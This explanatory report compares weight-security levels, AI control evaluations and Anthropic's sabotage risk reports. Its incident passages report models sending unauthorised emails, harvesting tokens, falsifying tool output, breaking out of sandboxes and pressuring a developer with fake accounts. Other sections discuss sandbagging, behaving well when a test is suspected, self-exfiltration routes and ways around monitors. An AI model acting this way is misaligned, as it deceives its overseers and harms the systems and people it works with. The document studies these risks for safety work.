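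Google DeepMind's two kinds of attacker can also work together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They would combine the defences against misuse and misalignment here. Redwood's list doesn't include a human accomplice, so a developer worried about one has to add it.

Shah and colleagues require the designers of a control evaluation to justify both teams' affordances and their own choice of trusted models. They also warn that stress tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety, because the red team may not have thought of every kind of attack.

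### A published rule for affordances

For human attackers, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the red team at least the affordances that the real attacker is expected to have. The safety case is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help someone cause large-scale harm.

Clymer and colleagues assume a "novice actor", meaning one person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if this person spends more than two weeks on it. On RAND's scale, the money alone could put the novice above OC2, whose ceiling is $10,000, even though a novice may be less skilled than the hobbyists in OC1. Stating money, experience and time separately avoids this problem.

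| | The novice | The red team |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little or no relevant experience | Contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards, plus members of the public |
| Access and information | What a customer can use and find out | The same or more |
| Resources | The internet, other AI models, a limited budget | The same or more |
| Attempts | As many as the novice has time for | As many as they like within a rate limit, with a score after each one |
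| Order of work | Has to follow the steps of the project | Any order, so they can start with the easiest requests |
| Motive | Wants to cause harm | Bonuses or prizes for success, and no shares in the developer |

In several rows, the red team has advantages that the novice would lack, such as receiving a score after each attempt and being able to skip the difficult parts of a project. Clymer and colleagues accept this to avoid overstating how well the safeguards work.

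The red team is also at a disadvantage because it can't break the law, so experts adjust the estimates for methods that only a criminal would use. Repeatedly closing the red team's accounts would leave it less time to test the other safeguards. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells the red team when it would have closed one, and adds the time that a real user would have lost, as estimated in a separate test.

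Under the rule, the members of the red team should be more competent on average than individual novices. After a model's release, however, far more people look for weaknesses, and a novice can use a method that someone much more skilled has posted online. Clymer and colleagues therefore continue the test for as long as the model is in use. The red team can search the internet for new methods and buy them, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The month is an example, and it would be too long for a harm that someone could cause within days.

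The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires companies to test their models with methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers and the way people are likely to use the model. This rule concerns how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's abilities, for instance by giving it tools or more computing time. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and recommends that they also specify the attackers and assumptions they have in mind. It does not cover measures against model theft, so a developer that follows it needs a separate statement about thieves.

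The affordances Redwood gives the red team fit the rule in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, although that rule was written for human attackers. A hostile model might know the safety measures and the kinds of task it will get, so the red team is allowed to know them too. The red team does not see the exact tasks in advance, because the model would not see them either.

The rule is harder to apply to a model. A developer can check what an ordinary customer can see and do. To establish what a model knows about its safety measures, the developer would have to consider everything the model could have learned from its training data, come across at work or guessed. Two teams could easily disagree about whether a particular affordance is realistic. Balesni and colleagues propose a judge for such disputes. The red team proposes an attack and a way to test it, and the team responsible for the safety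 measures may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge then decides whether the attack is fair, whether the test is good and whether the harm would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried this process extensively.

### Comparison with weight security

RAND's security levels and Redwood's control evaluations both involve specifying an adversary and then assessing how often it would succeed, but the two approaches divide this work differently.

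| | Weight security (RAND) | Control evaluation (Redwood) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Five classes of operation, from amateurs to the most capable states | The developer's own model, including all its copies |
| Assumed | People, money, time, infrastructure and starting access | Constant hostility, excellent planning, coordination, and knowledge of the measures and the work |
| Estimated or measured | Experts estimate each class's chance of success by each route | Evaluators count how often the model gets past the safety measures |
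| Willingness to attack | Part of the estimate | Assumed |
| Number of attempts | One operation for each score | Many test tasks, with the result given as a share |
| What counts as holding | The system can probably stop the attackers named for its level, or most of them | The success rate is low enough for the developer to accept |

The two kinds of percentage are not comparable because they treat willingness differently, as the row on willingness shows. RAND's scores already allow for attackers' reluctance, whereas a control evaluation measures the chance of harm if the model is hostile. To get the overall risk, a developer would have to multiply that chance by the chance that the model is hostile. If a hostile model would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the developer puts the chance of hostility at 10 per cent, the overall risk is 0.5 per cent. A company that publishes only this last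 figure hides its estimate of hostility, which is weaker evidence than the experimental result because it is mostly judgement.

A state that fails to steal the weights can send another team next month, whereas a developer that catches a model attempting sabotage can shut down every copy, because they all have the same weights. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*, leads to the model's discovery with probability *c*, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the developer shuts the model down at the first discovery, the chance that the model succeeds before then is *s*/(*s* + *c*), even with unlimited attempts.

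| Success per attempt | Discovery per attempt | Chance of success before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 50 per cent |

The success rate is the same in all three rows, but the danger differs by a factor of 50. A control evaluation that reports only the success rate therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge the danger. Balesni and colleagues expect developers to catch most failed attempts, but note that under some arrangements many could go unnoticed for a long time.

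The evidence for control is better in one important respect, because a developer can run its own model through hundreds of test tasks and publish the numerical results. RAND had to rely on expert opinion about the strongest thieves, since no AI company can test its defenses against a year-long attack by a hostile intelligence service. But the control results apply only to the model and safety measures tested, so the developer has to repeat the tests when it changes either.

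Neither approach has a fully objective standard for when the defence has held. RAND's levels rest on the undefined words "likely" and "most". In a control evaluation, the evaluators choose the harm, such as a backdoor in code, and the resulting success rate has no built-in pass mark. Shah and colleagues consider it crucial to define the outcomes that a control safety case must rule out, and simplify this by considering only catastrophic ones. Clymer and colleagues go furthest towards an objective standard by converting the red team's results into expected harm per year and comparing it with a limit set in advance, though they warn that many of the numbers are highly uncertain. A developer doesn't need a pass mark for its safety measures if it can show that the model is too limited to cause serious harm, an argument used in some risk reports.

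A control safety case also depends on weight security. Balesni and colleagues point out that such a case assumes the safety measures are always in place, but a thief could run the model without them. They conclude that a developer's security must match the level of interest from everyone who might want the model, including human insiders, AI insiders and the most capable states. A company that relies on a control evaluation therefore also has to state what kind of thief it assumes, because the result applies only to copies of the model that the company runs itself.

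## Risk reports that argue from measured limits of the model

In a control evaluation, the developer assumes that its model is hostile and measures how often it gets past the safeguards. A developer can instead argue from tests that its model is not inclined to do serious harm, or could not do it without getting caught. This describes the adversary less conservatively, because the developer measures what Redwood would assume. Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind since a pilot in 2025.

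### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report defines sabotage as a model acting on its own initiative and using its access inside an organisation to manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might do this because it always pursues a dangerous goal, pursues one in certain situations, or makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. The report excludes cases in which a person's harmful intentions play a central part.

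The danger also depends on how people use the model. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if a model can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what it does. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models work with as little oversight as senior engineers get. Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between. Anthropic used it heavily for coding and research, sometimes with no human operator.

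Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", based on four claims:

1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while Anthropic monitors it.

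The first and last of these are nearly the opposite of Redwood's assumptions that the model is consistently hostile and plans without leaving a readable trace.

For the first claim, Anthropic relies mainly on experience with the similar Opus 4.5, which customers and staff had used widely without any warning signs appearing. To check whether its training rewarded the pursuit of power, Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 read the code of each training environment and score the danger from 0 to 100. No environment scored above 18. This check depends on a single model's judgement of its successor's training. In separate experiments, researchers who tried to train misaligned models mostly got models that misbehaved inconsistently or readily confessed. This suggests that a model that sabotages subtly is hard to produce by accident, though most of the models in those experiments were weaker than Opus 4.6.

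In the tests behind the second claim, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission to complete a task, collected login tokens aggressively, or falsified the output of a tool that had failed. Anthropic attributes this to too much eagerness to finish assigned work, not to a hidden goal. It accepts that it cannot rule out context-dependent misalignment, meaning dangerous behaviour confined to rare situations it did not test, and assumes that some may exist.

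Good test results mean little if the model can fake them, so the second claim depends on the third. Evidence for the third includes Opus 4.6's careless errors, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident, and its results on a test called SHADE-Arena. In this test, evaluators tell the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, more than other recent models. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

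That conclusion depends on how many times the model has to succeed. At an 18 per cent success rate, a model that needed five successes in a row would get them about once in 5,300 tries (0.18⁵), but a model that needed only one would have nearly a one in five chance. Anthropic says the test does not provide strong evidence, partly because Anthropic only prompted the model and did not train it for the task. Such training is Redwood's remedy for a model that might perform badly on purpose. Anthropic also ran the planning test that Redwood had used, but Opus 4.6 performed so far below its apparent ability that Anthropic had no confidence in the results.

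Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor identified seven of the ten. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, which is one of the main ways Anthropic thinks a model could do serious harm. In another exercise, a person using an automated auditor found all three saboteurs, but nobody had trained those models to hide what they were doing.

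For the fourth claim, Anthropic tested whether the model's written reasoning contained a hidden code. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not make Opus 4.6 worse at mathematics, so it was not relying on a hidden code, at least in that subject. The evidence about long projects was mostly staff opinion. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic needed the survey because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests. Anthropic called its case for ruling out this ability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

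### Which part of the argument covers which danger

Anthropic adds safeguards to these four claims, mainly human review of code, limits on outgoing data, and a monitor that checks at least 10 per cent of most users' prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. If the monitor sampled exactly 10 per cent at random and never missed misbehaviour in a prompt it checked, its chance of catching a model at least once would be 10 per cent if the model misbehaved on one prompt, 65 per cent on ten and 99 per cent on 44. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a model that has to misbehave often than one that has to do so only once.

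Anthropic describes eight routes to catastrophe and rates how much reassurance it gets for each from the model's lack of inclination and from monitoring:

| Route | Misbehaviour required | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly doing poor work on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging particular safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
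| Putting backdoors in code to help future models | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running inside Anthropic without authorisation for a long time | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
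| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Monitoring is weak for the first route because poor work looks like ordinary error, even though the model would have to misbehave often. The case seems weakest for unauthorised running inside Anthropic, where monitoring is weak, the model's inclination gives only moderate reassurance, and Anthropic lists no other strong or moderate factor. Much of the remaining reassurance comes from how hard this would be for Opus 4.6, and it would be easier for a more capable model.

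Anthropic acknowledges that it had not tested its automatic monitoring from end to end. The monitors also did not cover every use inside the company, or any use by customers.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) repeated this rating in an assessment of the whole company. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* raised the rating to "low". It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

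Two accounts of the report give different reasons for the change. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's individual claims would have supported "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The reasons are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic grounds to trust its own methods less.

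The argument now has eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic then separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the second group into misalignment that would show up in many situations and misalignment limited to particular ones. For each, it considers three quantities:

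risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure its quantities. Most of the evidence that they are small comes from Anthropic looking for serious misalignment and not finding it. That result is reassuring only if the models can't hide such misalignment, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its first claim were false.

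Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the adversary. In February the definition included innocent mistakes, but Mowshowitz notes that the August edition explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating therefore rose even though Anthropic was counting fewer kinds of harm, and it could have risen more under the February definition. Mowshowitz objects to the change because much of the damage in the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in was a side effect of what the models were doing.

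The incidents also raise doubts about the February argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth case to the three break-ins by Claude models that the company had announced in July. Anthropic had found those three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it about seven months later, in August, in transcripts that the scan had missed. When Anthropic published its February argument, it therefore did not know that a version of the same model had recently broken into a real system.

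The January case is weak evidence of hostile goals, because the evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. It is better evidence about what Anthropic can fail to notice, although it happened in a test rather than in the everyday use that the February monitoring covered. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which makes another such oversight less likely.

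### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the August argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

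METR's most serious doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. If the methods would produce a rating of "low" either way, outsiders learn very little from the rating. METR therefore agreed with the result without endorsing the argument, and its agreement depends on the ability of Anthropic's models, which is the factor Anthropic is working hardest to change.

The agreement is also not an independent measurement, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

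METR (2025) had raised a related doubt about the pilot. It agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

Other companies would face the same difficulty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

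### How the argument expires

An argument based on a model's limits applies only to models with those limits. Anthropic says its appeal to experience likewise works only if the previous model had similar training and was not much less capable. Anthropic describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a large jump, so experience with Opus 4.6 was a poorer guide to Mythos Preview than experience with Opus 4.5 had been to Opus 4.6. The 2025 pilot was already incomplete because it covered Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

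A control evaluation also needs repeating for each new model. But its assumptions about hostility and planning remain cautious as models improve, whereas a better model can make a risk report's central assumption false.

Once every new model gets full marks on a test, the test can also no longer show that a model is limited. By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements, and the company said it was less confident about Model 2's abilities than it had been in earlier assessments.

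METR found similar problems in a separate part of Anthropic's reports, on models that automate research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion on this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared almost four months after that date, and a company could have newer models in use by then.

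### Models that suspect a test

Even before a model improves, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. In February, Anthropic called this the biggest challenge for its alignment tests. To make the tests harder to recognise, it used real tools and instructions from its own work. It also ran most of its important tests both normally and with the model's internal signs of suspicion suppressed. Anthropic concluded that the problem was under control for Opus 4.6, but expected it to grow.

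The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, shows how far evaluation awareness has grown. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Suppose a hostile model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it never suspected a test, it would pass 20 independent tests about once in a million tries. If it suspected 96 per cent of the tests, it would misbehave in only 2 per cent of all tests. It would then pass all 20 about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), and would pass 100 tests about 13 per cent of the time.

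The real effect could be much smaller. A model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it. A model that was just as suspicious in ordinary work would also behave just as well there. The danger comes from a difference in suspicion between the two settings, which can't be measured from tests alone.

Improvements are also hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the earlier UK incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

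The same question applies to Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios in Anthropic's tests, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

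Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in particular contexts as less dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere. Mowshowitz points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such misalignment would be absent from tests and present in ordinary use. Mowshowitz also argues that test awareness matters most if the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model has the most to gain from behaving well under observation. Control evaluations are less exposed to this problem because the red team makes the model attack.

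### OpenAI's safety cases

In its November 2026 statement on managing frontier risk, OpenAI adopted safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because the model's access changes at each stage, and evidence that a model is harmless in a sealed research environment does not show that it is harmless once it can edit the company's code.

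Safety cases can rest on different assumptions about the model, so the term alone does not show what a developer assumes. One safety case might argue that the model is too limited to do serious harm, as Anthropic does, and another that the safeguards would hold even if the model were capable and hostile. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training and its containment tests are closer to the second, because they allow for the possibility that the model might try to escape.

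OpenAI can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI's monitoring of training is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. A safety case that relies on stopping the model in time therefore has to include an estimate of how much harm the model could do in about half an hour.

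## How conservative the assumptions should be

Specialists in both weight security and AI control disagree about how strong an adversary a developer should assume. Anthropic's risk reports describe a weaker adversary than Redwood's control evaluations do, and a company that plans for theft by criminals assumes a weaker adversary than one that plans for theft by states. The choice affects how much security costs and which safety measures seem worthwhile.

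### Does a defence against the strong also stop the weak?

The main argument for caution is that a defence that holds against a strong adversary also holds against a weaker one, so a developer that doesn't know how strong its adversary is should plan for the stronger. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research applies this argument to control, saying that safety measures that work under Redwood's assumptions would also be enough if some of those assumptions turned out to be false. RAND builds the same reasoning into its attacker classes, each of which includes the abilities of all the classes below it.

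Defenses against a stronger adversary also cover a weaker one only if the stronger adversary can do everything the weaker one can. RAND meets this condition by definition, since it assumes that a state has an insider's access. But a real intelligence service may have nobody inside the company. If a company plans for such a service and prepares only for attacks from outside, its own staff could still steal the weights.

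What an adversary is willing to do matters as well as what it is able to do. A terrorist group might attempt an armed raid that a state would avoid if it wanted to keep the theft secret. In control evaluations, a hostile model that plans carefully would avoid conspicuous damage, but a confused one might delete a database. A red team that imitates the careful planner has no reason to test for such accidents, so passing its test is little evidence that they won't happen.

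The argument also leaves out cost. Taken to its conclusion, it rules out every defence, because a developer can always imagine an adversary that would get through. The only safe course would then be not to have the model. Shlegeris notes that many people worried about AI do favour not building or deploying a very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. He accepts that control is less cautious, but thinks it is much more achievable in the political conditions he expects. He thinks planners have to relax their assumptions somewhere to be able to plan at all.

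Preparing for the strongest attacker can make a company less safe if it draws money away from ordinary precautions. A company that builds a shielded room to protect against states but neglects its software updates is still vulnerable to criminals. This is a reason to follow RAND's advice and complete one security level before investing in the next.

### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what the two lowest security levels (SL1 and SL2) require. They differed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed about the whole idea of SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures were already enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation (OC5).

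Both of these opposite views imply that SL5 isn't worth implementing, because it is unnecessary if SL3 stops everyone and futile if nothing hinders OC5. Only people between the extremes have a reason to implement it. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view, so the extremes may have had very few supporters.

Neither extreme is easy to test with public evidence. RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. These breaches show that heavy investment can fail, but outsiders don't know how many attempts the same defences stopped. The view that SL3 is enough is hard to refute because the state operations that would disprove it are the most likely to stay secret.

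The experts' level of disagreement also varied by type of attack. They differed little over ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. Their opinions varied widely on physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers and the use of human agents, which fewer attackers attempt and fewer academics study. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed that nobody really knows. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, so few would probably call it excessive to plan for a dishonest employee.

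Experts disagreed about how many people should have permission to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that companies can reduce this disagreement with software interfaces that let people work with the weights but make them hard to copy.

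An invented example shows how much such an interface could help. Suppose that each person with access independently has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of trying to steal the weights, or of unwittingly letting someone else try:

| People with access | Interface | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | None | 99 per cent |
| 1,000 | Stops 49 of every 50 attempts | 10 per cent |

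If an interface stops 98 per cent of attempts to steal the weights, a thousand people using it are no more dangerous than twenty with direct access. The experts who wanted to drastically cut the number of people with access would presumably doubt that any interface could stop that share of a state's attempts.

The experts also had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting how fast data can leave systems with access to the weights. Supporters thought these limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. RAND included hardware limits at SL4 anyway, and the SL5 Standard relies on them heavily. In 2026 Anthropic decided to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which suggests that at least some such restrictions are workable, though it doesn't show that they would stop a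 state attacker.

The experts overwhelmingly supported two recommendations. The first was for companies to have modern, well-built security foundations, without which the other measures work poorly. The second was to make progress on confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it. A company can pursue both without deciding who is right about OC5.

### Preparing for states early

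Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now, before the disagreement is settled, and deciding later whether to use them. If national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do so. Developing the tools does not by itself slow AI research, because companies can keep working as they do now until somebody decides that a model needs the protection.

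The proposal begins with small pilot facilities that would run finished models but not train new ones. These would let engineers test the security technology, and could also house a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that each part of the programme would be worthwhile even without the rest.

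The option of moving a company's best model into a building where work is slower and more restricted is useful only if companies take it. Nevo warns of a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't. The same pressure would discourage the move, and it would probably be stronger by the time the move was needed. Nevo leaves open whether the government would require the move, reward it or leave it to each company.

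The tools might also be out of date by the time they are finished. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate, approve and coordinate every change. This is a reason to start early, but it also means a facility designed to stop today's state attackers may face stronger ones when it opens. The money is well spent only if engineers can keep improving the design after construction.

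Implementing the higher security levels would slow research, though nobody is sure by how much. At SL4, RAND recommends that a company put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. At SL5, engineers might not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a model that customers are using. The measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture were the most controversial among RAND's experts, who gave very different estimates of their drawbacks and benefits.

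Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers in 2026, which gives some idea of the effort that lower security levels require. Assessments reported in December still placed the company at or just below SL3, so protecting against states would presumably take considerably more work.

The Financial Times quoted two former US officials, Brianna Rosen and Anne Neuberger, who emphasised different remedies. Rosen wanted the government to provide classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise, according to Mehta. Companies can't easily judge from public evidence how strong state attackers are, so this help would let them decide what adversary to assume. Neuberger wanted the government to require more of the companies and saw a mismatch between what they say about the risks and what they spend on security, according to Faisal.

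The two remedies, classified briefings and legal requirements, complement each other. A company that received briefings could still decide that speed matters more than security, while a company under a legal requirement but without briefings might have to stop attackers whose methods it isn't allowed to know. Anthropic concedes that its security falls short against the strongest attackers and says it is investing heavily to close the gap. It would therefore disagree with someone like Neuberger mostly about how quickly it should act and whether it should have a choice.

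### Why Shlegeris assumes a capable schemer

In control evaluations, the most cautious assumptions are about the model's planning, coordination and knowledge of the safety measures. Shlegeris's first argument for them is that they may be true. A model may well learn or guess what the safety measures are, and planning around them may not be very hard. He thinks a person with an IQ of 140 who knows some game theory can often find a nearly optimal strategy within an hour, at least against the measures he expects companies to use.

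He is less sure of some other assumptions. He thinks it "could go either way" whether the copies of a model could all settle on the same secret signal. But he adds that training models not to scheme may shift the odds away from incompetent schemers and towards competent ones.

The assumptions are also hard to test, because training a model to reveal an ability may teach it the ability. If a developer trained its model to misbehave at an exact and very low rate, the training would probably succeed, since neural networks learn this skill easily. But the developer wouldn't know whether the model had the skill before the training. Shlegeris expects that, without substantial advances in research, developers will have to rely mostly on a model's general ability and guesswork.

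Fixed assumptions also make a safety standard harder to game, because a company that has to assume a capable planner gains nothing from experiments suggesting that its model plans poorly. If the company could instead argue that its model is a poor planner or doesn't know the safeguards, it could construct a misleading case on purpose. It could also do so by accident, by running many weak experiments and relying on those that happened to look reassuring. If each of 20 independent experiments had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that a model was safe, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did.

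### His reservations

Shlegeris thinks that about half of control research should make his conservative assumptions. He does not think most of the risk comes from models that fit all of them. He considers it plausible that the first dangerous models will be schemers with important weaknesses, followed by schemers that fit the assumptions and then by far more powerful schemers. He is also enthusiastic about research on the weaker models that may come first.

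The Hugging Face break-in fits the idea that weaker models can already cause trouble, since it involved no known long-term plan or conspiracy among copies of the model. OpenAI had not applied ordinary monitoring to the model that escaped. Doing so might have helped a great deal, whether or not it would have stopped a model far better at strategy.

Conservative evaluations can make some cheap measures look worthless. For example, a developer might have a second copy of a model check the first copy's work. If evaluators assume that the copies always cooperate against the developer, the check catches nothing. But if the copies have a 30 per cent chance of cooperating, and the check catches 80 per cent of attacks when they don't, it catches 56 per cent of attacks on average. Shlegeris thinks that evaluators similarly undervalue tools that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity,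 and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour before release.

He proposes spending most of the effort on conservative evaluations and then giving these other measures some extra credit case by case. This is sensible for a company that wants to be safe, but less suitable for a regulator, because deciding how much credit to give requires the same uncertain judgements about the model that the conservative assumptions were supposed to avoid.

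The assumed strategist can also be unrealistically good. In one study, working out how often a hostile model should attack was so complicated that Redwood's researchers used a numerical method running on specialised chips. Shlegeris calls it "basically absurd" to think that a model could do this unaided, but he kept the assumption because he knew of no equally principled alternative. Anyone who assumed a weaker strategist would have to choose how weak, and could easily choose a level that made the safety measures look better than they are.

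Shlegeris became less enthusiastic about the conservative assumptions over a year, mainly because he came to doubt that anyone would hold companies to them. The companies all considered such caution too expensive, and strong regulation looked less likely. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that, if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, no leading company would follow a plan shown by clear evidence to keep catastrophic risk below 1 per cent a year.

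Shlegeris doubts that anyone will insist on a demonstrated risk of AI takeover below 1 per cent, but he thinks that if governments or companies did, it would be reasonable to require all of his assumptions. OpenAI's adoption of safety cases in November 2026 is some evidence against his pessimism, though a safety case can rest on a model's measured limits, which is the kind of argument that conservative assumptions would exclude.

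### Critics who think control assumes too little

Other critics object that control evaluations are not cautious enough, because a superintelligent model could always get past the safeguards. Shlegeris expects such models to exist eventually. He thinks developers will first build models that are very dangerous and extremely useful but still controllable, and he intends control for those models.

Oliver Habryka challenged this hope in a 2024 dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. His most important objection was that the success rate in a control evaluation, which evaluators measure instead of assuming, could be too low. Language models are far better than people at predicting the next word of a text, yet nobody can get them to apply that level of skill to other tasks. A hostile model might likewise be much better at pursuing its own goals than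 at anything evaluators could train it to do. Assuming an excellent planner would not correct the measurement.

Greenblatt replied that evaluators only have to bring out as much ability as the model could bring out of itself, and that current models were not good at this either. Greenblatt conceded that the problem could be "pretty bad" for abilities far beyond human level. Greenblatt and Habryka also disagreed about whether a hostile model could resist training. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that training on some 10,000 examples would make such a model do useful work on long tasks, even if it could reason for hours in a form nobody could read. Habryka was much more pessimistic, and argued that anyone in the model's position could easily underperform on purpose.

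Habryka also feared that control would make models better at deception. When a developer catches a model trying to escape and trains it not to, the model may learn what the developer can detect. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen but expected the training to also improve the model's goals. A developer could also avoid much of the problem by using the caught attempts to train a separate monitor instead of the model. Evaluators can assume from the start that the model has practiced getting past the safeguards, though the developer's margin of safety would then be considerably smaller.

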